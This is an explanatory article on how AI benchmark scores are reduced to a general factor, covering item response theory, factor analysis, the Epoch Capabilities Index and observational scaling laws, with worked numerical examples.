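# One general capability or many separate skills: what AI benchmark scores show

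## How benchmark scores are turned into a general factor

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to an AI system and score together, usually as the share solved. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish results on dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and office work. Statisticians can reduce these results to a few numbers, sometimes just one, using methods psychologists first developed for human intelligence tests. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that is positively related to scores on all or nearly all the tests, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do well across the tests.

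Individual answers often seem inconsistent with the idea of one general capability. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues on 24 November 2026, presents 544 prompts that people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Models from several companies get it wrong, even though language models now reach gold-medal standard in programming contests and help to prove new mathematics. Researchers call such large differences in one model's success across items or tasks an uneven profile, or jaggedness. Yet a model that ranks high on one benchmark usually ranks high on the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks.

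This agreement has three main interpretations. The first is that models differ in one underlying ability. The second is that the agreement is a by-product of shared causes, mainly training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Other possible causes are contamination, where benchmark items or close equivalents appear in the training data, and distillation, where one model is trained on the outputs of another. Because of such causes, a model family (the models one developer builds with one recipe at several sizes) could improve on every test at once without any single underlying ability. The third interpretation is that models have several separate abilities that happen to rise together. All three interpretations start from the same tables of scores and use much the same statistics.

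### From items to benchmark scores

The most detailed table of benchmark results has a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) filled tables of this kind with 568,900 answers from about 100 language models to mathematics and general-knowledge questions in up to 11 languages. The average of a model's row is its benchmark score. Most work on the general factor starts from a second, much smaller table that lists each model's scores on many benchmarks.

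Averaging discards information, as *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) illustrates with two hypothetical benchmarks, made of different items, on which a model earns the same score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, provides a real example. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are the two leading models on it, but their scores on individual tasks correlate at only 0.42. The scores differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra ahead on six. With five runs per task, some of that gap may be due to chance.

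How high models score also depends on which items are chosen. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions in which numbers distract from a practical obstacle. In the title example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and the short distance can lead a model to recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. The researchers kept the versions that had made a strong model fail. Claude Opus 4.7 then avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, the two best results among 12 models. Wu and colleagues point out that these figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

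Item response theory goes back to the single cells. It gives the probability that a model solves an item, from one number for the model and, in its three-parameter form, three numbers for the item:

P(model i solves item j) = c_j + (1 − c_j) / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ is the model's ability. The guessing parameter c is the success rate of a model with almost no ability, which is 0.25 for blind guessing among four options. The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between c and 1, so changing b moves the curve left or right. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve climbs at that point.

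If an item has b = 0, c = 0.25 and a = 1, models with abilities of −2, 0 and +2 solve it 34%, 62.5% and 91% of the time. With a = 3, they solve it 25%, 62.5% and nearly 100% of the time, so the item separates weak from strong models far more sharply. Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model. Also giving all items the same a produces the one-parameter, or Rasch, model, in which items differ only in difficulty.

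Some of these parameters are more trustworthy than others. Dhar and colleagues fitted all three versions of the model separately in each language and checked whether the items kept the same order when translated. On the mathematics questions, agreement across the 11 languages was 0.54 for difficulty in the one-parameter model, where 1 means identical orderings, but only 0.19 for discrimination in the two-parameter model. Difficulty seems to depend largely on the question itself, while discrimination is affected considerably more by the language version used.

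The formula also assumes that more capable models do better on every item, which was not true of the car-wash question. In February 2026 the start-up Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, according to Mynavi News' *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026). The models could answer only "drive" or "walk", so random guessing would have produced about 26 right answers, but only 11 models were right at the first attempt. Over ten repetitions GPT-5 was right three times, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and lighter model, was right every time. A floor of one half cannot fit this item, because most models did worse than guessing. Even if an analyst let c fall towards zero, the formula would still wrongly predict that GPT-5 does better than Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

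### Correlation and the positive manifold

Analysts standardise benchmark scores before comparing them, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores vary across models. They subtract the benchmark's mean across models from each score, then divide by the benchmark's standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean. The Pearson correlation between two benchmarks is the average product of their standardised scores. It is 1 when the two sets of scores fit a rising straight line exactly, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when they fit a falling straight line exactly. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to the models' ranks, which suits benchmarks where many scores are close to 100%.

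A positive manifold is a pattern in which every pair of tests correlates positively across the test-takers. Charles Spearman described it for human mental tests in 1904, and it also appears in language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average correlation between sets was 0.64. Two sets that both require recalling attributes from a list correlated at 0.93, while a test of sports knowledge and a puzzle about who is lying correlated at only 0.11. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations for all 15 pairs among six well-known benchmarks, but a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge correlated at only 0.04. Some of those pairs may rest on as few as five models, too few to tell a correlation of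 0.04 from a substantial one.

Standardising removes unevenness relative to people and leaves unevenness relative to other models, which is the only kind that lowers the correlation between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of intuitive questions about images and video on which people score 93.1%, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). That profile is very uneven by human standards. But the median score of the 25 models on the visual test was 30.9%, and GPT-6 Astra came first. Both results place it near the top of its field, so they raise the correlation between the two benchmarks.

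### Principal components and parallel analysis

A table of 19 benchmarks contains 171 separate correlations, too many to take in at a glance. The first principal component condenses them into a weighted sum of the standardised scores. The weights are chosen to make this sum vary as much as possible between models, with their squares adding up to one. The second component is calculated in the same way from the variation the first leaves over, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

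A component's eigenvalue is its variance. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of ten benchmarks add up to 10. A first eigenvalue of 7.5 therefore means that the first component accounts for 75% of the total variance. A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the component. If all the loadings on the first component are positive, that component is a candidate for the general factor.

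Later components describe contrasts between benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance in five benchmarks and the second for 7%. School arithmetic and short programming exercises load positively on the second component, while graduate-level science and competition mathematics load negatively. A model's score on this component therefore shows which of the two pairs it handles better than its overall level would suggest. The contrast is small, since 7% of the variance in five benchmarks is about a third of one benchmark's variance.

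Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning one that accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. The rule can keep a component that reflects only chance, because even unrelated columns of numbers correlate slightly in a finite sample, which is enough to lift the largest eigenvalue above 1.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large eigenvalues can get by chance. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds that of its random counterpart. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a study of creative ability in 83 models across six domains, found a first eigenvalue of 4.89 out of a possible 6, or 81.5% of the variance. This was well above the threshold of 1.53, the 95th percentile from 1,000 random tables.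 Kaiser's threshold of 1 would have let through a lot of noise.

The same procedure gives different numbers of factors on different tables. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance and on which every benchmark loaded above 0.76. Kearns kept five factors for the 19 puzzle sets. Part of the difference comes from the number of models. With 4,395 models, chance correlations are close to zero and the random eigenvalues are close to 1, so weaker components can exceed them and be kept. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) concludes that the number of factors beyond the general one depends on the retention rule as much as on the data, and cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for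 total variance.

### Latent factors and test-specific error

Principal components summarise scores. A latent factor model tries to explain them, by unobserved abilities plus an error that belongs to each test alone. For one model's scores on a set of benchmarks, Kearns writes it as

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of scores, f the list of abilities, L the table of loadings that translate abilities into scores, and e the list of errors. With a single ability and standardised scores, the equation makes a sharp prediction: the correlation between any two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. The errors play no part in it, since each affects only its own benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single capability score that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks, likewise assumes one dimension.

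Principal component analysis has no error term like e. The full set of components reproduces every score exactly, including its flaws, and Kearns shows that in this respect the method amounts to a latent factor model with the errors set to zero. This is a strong assumption, because an oddly worded instruction, an unusual answer format or a batch of mislabelled answers can change scores on one benchmark for reasons unrelated to a shared ability. A latent factor model can assign this variation to e, while a principal component absorbs part of it. However, e also includes any real skill that only one benchmark requires, and a single table of scores is not enough to separate that skill from noise.

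Researchers use the model in two ways. In an exploratory analysis, they estimate every loading and name the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide beforehand which abilities should influence which tests, fix the remaining loadings at zero, and check how well the resulting model reproduces the correlations.

Both versions normally assume that scores rise with ability in a straight line, but the item response curve is S-shaped, flattening near its floor and ceiling. When Kearns fitted five factors to the raw scores, the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. Transforming the scores to straighten the curve improved the fit, and the two largest factors then accounted for 41% and 37%. A single factor can therefore dominate partly because of the scale used for the scores.

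### A worked example with five benchmarks

Suppose five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7, which is close to what researchers find. Because the correlations are equal, the first component weights the benchmarks equally. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8, the sum of one benchmark's variance of 1 and its correlations with the other four. The first component therefore accounts for 3.8/5 = 76% of the variance. The other four components have eigenvalues of 0.3 each, far below the usual thresholds for keeping a component, so an analyst would report one strong general factor.

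A model's residual on a benchmark is its actual score minus the score predicted from its general level. The first component accounts for 76% of the variance in each benchmark, so the residuals have a standard deviation √0.24, or about 0.49, times that of the scores. If the scores on every benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is about 7 points. If the residuals also follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one score in three misses its prediction by more than this, and a model's highest and lowest residuals are about 19 points apart on average.

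A one-factor latent model of the same correlations gives slightly different figures. Each loading must be √0.7, or about 0.84, so that the product of any two is 0.7. The common ability then explains 70% of the variance, and the other 30% is error with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The first component explains six percentage points more than the common ability because the weighted sum also picks up test-specific error. This gap shrinks as benchmarks are added. With 20 benchmarks at the same correlation, the first component explains 71.5% of the variance.

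On these numbers, a strong general factor and visible unevenness must therefore coexist. The factor predicts well which model will score higher when their general levels are far apart, because a model that is two standard deviations better overall will win on nearly every benchmark. When two models are at the same general level, the factor predicts no difference between them, so the gap on any one benchmark comes only from the residuals and has a standard deviation of about 10 points.

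## The case for one general capability

People who believe in one general capability interpret the general factor as a real ability. They think scores on different tests rise together because models differ mainly in that one underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "deep" world. In that world, developers can only raise the underlying ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. If this is right, the choice of tests should hardly affect how models rank, and one number per model should reproduce most of its scores. Both predictions hold up fairly well.

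### Early factor analyses: 85% and 66%

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed the results of 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the company Hugging Face's public table for openly available models. He dropped the subtests on which too many models did no better than guessing. Nearly all of the 22 remaining subtests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. The average correlation between subtests was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. One factor also accounted for 85% of the variance in a separate set of 88 models on ten language-understanding tests.

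Ilić also checked whether the choice of subtests mattered. He drew 20 at random, split them into two sets of ten, and scored every model on the general factor of each set. Across 100 repetitions, the two scores had an average correlation of 0.99. This strongly supports a single general ability, although high agreement is to be expected when the subtests come largely from one exam.

In 2024 Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac published a stricter analysis in the journal *Intelligence*. Many entries on the leaderboard are slight variants of one another, so they kept only 591 of their 3,862 models. They assembled 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In human samples, mental tests usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general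 factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Later papers that cite 85% of the variance for AI models take that figure from the 2023 preprint. The 66% is the better figure to use because it comes from a more varied set of tests and a sample with fewer near-copies.

Ilić and Gignac predicted four group abilities beneath the general one, based on theories of human intelligence, but that model produced negative error variances, which are impossible. A single-factor model fitted poorly. They settled on a bifactor model, in which a test can depend both on the general factor and on a narrower factor that is uncorrelated with it. Only the knowledge and reading tests needed a narrower factor. They also had to allow extra correlation within three pairs of tests. The final model fitted acceptably, but they had built it after seeing the data, so its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction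 would have been.

They also reported an omega hierarchical of 0.94, against values in the middle to high 0.80s for people. Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance in the total score, summed over all the tests, that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_n)² / Var(total)

Here each λ is a test's loading on the general factor. In the earlier example of five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, the top of the fraction is 25 × 0.7 = 17.5 and the variance of the total is 5 + 20 × 0.7 = 19, so omega is 0.92. The general factor explains only 70% of the variance in any one benchmark, but omega is higher because the errors partly cancel when the scores are added. A value of 0.94 therefore means that ranking models by their total on the 12 tests is almost the same as ranking them on the general factor, though the factor may determine individual test scores much less closely.

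Models' test scores probably correlate more strongly than people's partly because the tests are more reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur on an equivalent test. The 12 tests given to models, half of which have more than 500 items, had a median reliability of 0.97. Ilić and Gignac estimate that the subtests of a standard human intelligence test reach perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Unreliable scores correlate less strongly than the abilities they measure. When two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by that reliability corrects for this. The correction raises the average human correlation from about 0.48 to about 0.61 but the model average only from 0.73 to 0.75, so reliability accounts for a little under half of the gap.

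The similarity of the tests may explain some of the rest. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. In the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of human intelligence tests, the verbal subtests correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or general achievement, meaning skills that models acquired by training on similar material.

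### The Epoch Capabilities Index

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, every model takes every test. The records of leading commercial models are much patchier, because developers report different benchmarks and testers drop old ones once models approach 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to place all these models on one scale, with funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI uses their method for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

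score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter item response model, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single test items. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Suppose that models P and Q take an easy benchmark with difficulty 0, that Q and R take a hard one, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. P scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. Q scores 88%, so its capability is 2. Q scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. R scores 73% on it, so R's capability is 4, which is 4 units above P's. In practice the slopes are also unknown, and one shared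 model isn't enough to determine both a slope and a difficulty, so the method needs many models that have taken more than one benchmark.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The data alone therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense sentence completion, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

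Epoch AI rescales the results for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's documentation. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 125.8, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, the highest value up to then. The scale has no maximum, and values are meaningful only in comparison with each other. When the index began, a difference of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. New results can shift the values of old models slightly because Epoch AI fits all the data together.

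Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general value of 160. A specialised model can therefore have a low general value but be very capable in its own field.

The formula assumes a single capability, so a ranking from the index is not evidence that only one exists. Ho and colleagues write that this assumption "is of course not the case" and defend it as the simplest place to start. The evidence for a single capability is how well the formula predicts scores. Its predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These are good results for one number per model, although Ho and colleagues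 tested the predictions on the same scores they had used to fit the curve.

METR's time horizons provided a more independent check. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then used it to predict the remaining 40%. The capability estimate accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accounted for 75% on its own, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Six benchmarks did better than the capability estimate, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data. We would expect the capability estimate to beat most single benchmarks if they all measured the same thing with some noise. But a combination of several separate abilities could also beat most of them, because long tasks may need many of those abilities at once.

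### Agreement between different kinds of benchmark

If models had separate talents for mathematics and programming, their scores on mathematics benchmarks should correlate much more strongly with one another than with their scores on programming benchmarks. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and only somewhat lower, 0.68, between benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI swaps the two figures in one place, but its summary describes the correlations across categories as nearly as high as those within them, which fits only the order given here.) However, the categories are broad, and some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common.

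Epoch AI's principal component analysis gave a similar result with a wider mix of tasks. It used benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The 12 largest weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, belonged to benchmarks as different as graduate-level science, competition mathematics, code editing, computer-aided design and video games, so no single subject dominated. In a parallel analysis, the first component was far larger than its counterpart in random data, the second was borderline, and the others were no larger than noise.

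Half the variance is well below 85%, but these benchmarks have much less in common than the sections of an exam. The estimate also depends on how Epoch AI filled in missing scores. It used a weighted average from the five most similar models, which may add to the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI considers the single dimension a good approximation but takes no firm view on its cause. It thinks benchmark scores would look much the same if developers were improving many unrelated abilities separately but at the same time.

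### Six structures compared on individual answers

Even when the first component is strong, several factors may describe the scores better. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures directly, using about 88 million individual answers from 4,287 models to the questions in six benchmarks. These benchmarks make up a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Two of them, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, test knowledge and science. BIG-Bench Hard consists of reasoning puzzles, and MuSR of long stories that call for several steps of informal reasoning. Of the other two, one covers competition mathematics, and the other, IFEval, checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

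Hardy and colleagues could not feasibly analyze all of the more than 20,000 items at once, so they drew a small sample of items from each benchmark, fitted all six structures to it, and repeated this many times. They measured how badly each structure reproduced the correlations between items using an index called RMSEA, for which lower is better. They also tested predictions on answers they had held back, using the AUC, which is the probability that a structure assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

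| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | AUC on held-back answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every item | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general factor that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
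| Bifactor | A general factor plus an uncorrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, with benchmark factors free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which is close to the best on both measures and fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the repeated samples. Independent factors predict individual answers equally well, but this is compatible with a general ability. A factor estimated from one benchmark's items already includes the model's general level, so it can predict other answers on that benchmark without data from the other benchmarks. Independent factors do not explain why the benchmarks correlate. A single general factor explains much of that correlation, though it predicts individual answers slightly less accurately.

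The correlated-factors structure is close to the view that models have several separate but related abilities, so its poor predictions need careful interpretation. It can describe any data that the hierarchy describes correctly, because the hierarchy is a special case of it. Its low AUC must therefore come from the difficulty of estimating such a flexible structure from small samples of items, and Hardy and colleagues expect larger samples to favour more complex structures. Their comparison supports the bifactor structure as an economical description, but it cannot show that the abilities are really arranged that way.

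When each benchmark had its own independent factor, the reliability of the MMLU-Pro factor was 0.69 and that of the BIG-Bench Hard factor was 0.62. These fell to 0.29 and 0.25 in the bifactor structure, which adds a general factor, so most of what these two benchmarks consistently measured was general. The mathematics and instruction-following factors were much more reliable in that structure, at 0.62 and 0.68. The MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard results therefore support the case for one general capability, but models also differ in mathematics and in following instructions in ways their general level does not explain.

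Even under the better structures, some pairs of items were more closely related than the factors predicted, including pairs from different benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the items, so that each benchmark label covered a random mixture, and found that the flexible structures still fitted well. The boundaries between benchmarks therefore explain only part of what the general factor leaves unexplained. Shared answer formats and overlapping skills are possible causes of the rest. The bifactor structure scored only 0.80 on a conventional index of fit, compared with 0.70 for one general factor and 0.31 for independent factors. Researchers usually look for at least 0.95, but Hardy and colleagues argue that statisticians set such thresholds for far smaller datasets.

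Two features of the study could make the general factor look stronger than it is. In research on people, bifactor models tend to absorb leftover dependence between items into the general factor, and nobody has established whether they do the same with language models. Also, many of the 4,287 entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models, and the comparison of structures did not correct for this.

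Hardy and colleagues later accounted for such differences by adjusting for model size, who had submitted each model and how they had tuned it. They then ranked the models on the general factor. This ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own, so the factor is a good guide to which models are broadly strong. But it is a poor guide to which model is best, since only one of the about 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of the new ranking.

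### Why the shares of variance are not comparable

Researchers often quote the share of variance as if it measured how general language models' abilities are.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić, 2023 | 1,232 | 22 subtests, mostly from MMLU | Factor analysis, one factor | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 tests | Bifactor model | 66% |
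| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Varied benchmarks from 2023 or later | Principal components, gaps filled | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | First eigenvalue | 81.5% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90% |
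| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 puzzle sets | Factor analysis, five factors | 72% of the explained variance |

The methods measure different quantities. A general factor in a bifactor model excludes the test-specific error that a first principal component includes, as well as the variance assigned to narrower factors. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's data, the first component must account for at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or 75%, of the variance. Their bifactor model gave 66% for the same scores. Kearns's 72% is a share of only the variance that his five factors together explained.

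The share also depends on which tests are included. In Ilić and Gignac's data, three composites of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so a set of only such tests would yield a share close to 100%. Epoch AI's share is lower partly because its benchmarks range from science questions to video games.

The spread of the models can have an even larger effect. Suppose an analyst keeps the same five benchmarks, which all correlate at 0.7, but includes only models whose general levels are half as spread out. The common part of each benchmark's variance shrinks to a quarter, from 0.7 to 0.175, while the error stays at 0.3. The correlation drops to 0.175/0.475, or 0.37, and the first component's share falls from 76% to 49%, even though the benchmarks and the nature of the ability haven't changed.

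Real samples of models differ at least this much. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, has results only for models released since December 2024, and their order can more easily change from one benchmark to the next.

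The comparison with people has the same weakness. The models Ilić and Gignac studied ranged from around 100 million to 238 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and there is no way to say how wide a range of human ability would match that. The general factor may explain a larger share of the variation in scores among models than among people simply because the models are a more varied group.

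## Observational scaling laws: predicting performance from a few components

If a few components summarise what language models can do, they should also predict scores on tasks that weren't used to find them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this on tasks that many researchers considered unpredictable. Its method extends scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

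To fit a conventional scaling law, researchers plot the logarithm of error against the logarithm of training compute for models in one family, then extend the resulting straight line. Few outsiders can afford to train a model family, and most public families contain only three to five models. When Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from single families, the forecasts from Qwen1.5 and from OPT were each accurate on one task and poor on another.

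The same compute produces better models in some families than in others, so plotting several families together against compute doesn't help much. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with components of benchmark scores, which place all families on one scale. They call the results observational scaling laws because they used existing models rather than training their own.

### The three equations

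The first equation describes a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks:

B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

B is the score of model m on benchmark i, minus the average across models. S lists the model's components, usually three, and γ lists the weights that link them to the benchmark. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. This is ordinary principal component analysis. It assumes that a few components are enough and that a benchmark depends on them in the same way in every model family.

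The second equation relates the components to training compute C within a family f:

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

Here ν is the family's starting level, and θ is the gain, assumed constant, from each tenfold increase in compute. Both have a separate entry for each component, so a family can be efficient at turning compute into programming ability but not into general knowledge.

The third equation predicts Y, the share of a harder task that the model solves:

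log(Y_m / (1 − Y_m)) ≈ β · S_m + α

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The boldest assumption is that β and α depend on the task but are the same for every model family. Two models with the same components should therefore do equally well on the task, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little.

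If researchers have already tested a model on the ordinary benchmarks, they can forecast its performance with only the first and third equations. They need the second equation to predict how a larger model in the same family would do. Ruan and colleagues also use the second equation to express any model's capability as the compute that Meta's Llama-2 family would need to match it.

### A worked prediction

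Suppose three benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and programming, and the average scores are 50%, 30% and 20%. The first component has weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the second has weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Model P scores 80%, 60% and 50%, which is 0.3 above the average each time. Its components are

first: 0.3 × (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 0.5

second: 0.3 × (−2/3 + 1/3 + 2/3) = 0.1

An analyst has fitted β = (4, 5) and α = −3 for a harder task, using weaker models. P's predicted log odds are 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 − 3 = −0.5, which corresponds to solving 38% of the task.

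Model Q scores 90%, 60% and 30%. Its first component is also 0.5, but its second is −0.1, so its log odds are −1.5 and its predicted score is 18%. If the analyst dropped the second component and kept the other numbers, both models would have a predicted score of 27%.

Now suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.4 to the first component and 0.1 to the second in P's family.

| Training compute | First component | Second component | Log odds | Predicted score |
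|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of P's | −0.3 | −0.1 | −4.7 | 1% |
| 1/10 of P's | 0.1 | 0.0 | −2.6 | 7% |
| P's | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 10 times P's | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 83% |

The components rise steadily, but the task score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Someone who had tested only the two smallest models could easily mistake the later rise for a sudden new ability.

### The components of 77 models

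Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models, which are trained only to continue text. The models came from 21 families, and the eight benchmarks ranged from general knowledge and common sense to school mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

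Ruan and colleagues centred the scores but did not standardise them, so benchmarks on which models differ widely have more weight in these shares. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has little weight because its scores vary less. It also fits poorly with the idea of a general ability. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, scores on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag rise from 27% to 70%, while TruthfulQA scores fall from 48% to 33%. Standardising would have given TruthfulQA more weight and probably lowered the first component's share.

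Within families, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) above 0.9. This only modestly supports the second equation, because many families have just three or four models and almost any steady rise through so few points gives a high R². The lines for the second and third components fitted less well.

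Model families differ in their mix of skills as well as their overall efficiency. Meta made CodeLlama 7B by training Llama-2 7B further on a large amount of code, which raised the total training compute by about a quarter. The score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 13% to 34%, but the MMLU score fell from 44% to 31%. Three components can represent this change, whereas a single component can only move both scores in the same direction.

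### Forecasts for held-out models

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models score at chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. Ruan and colleagues chose four tasks considered emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. They fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and predicted the scores of the 30 others. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the smaller models already had nearly perfect scores. They also removed the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K from the predictors.

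With so many models on one plot, the apparent jumps in performance became smooth curves. Models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where performance would rise. Forecasts from the components had a much lower mean squared error on the held-out models than forecasts from training compute. When Ruan and colleagues varied the share of models they held out, three components gave a much lower overall error than compute in seven of eight comparisons. The forecast did not match the actual trend on another task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet.

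However, the comparison with compute is uneven, because the components come from tests of the same models whose scores the analyst wants to predict, while a developer knows a model's compute before testing it.

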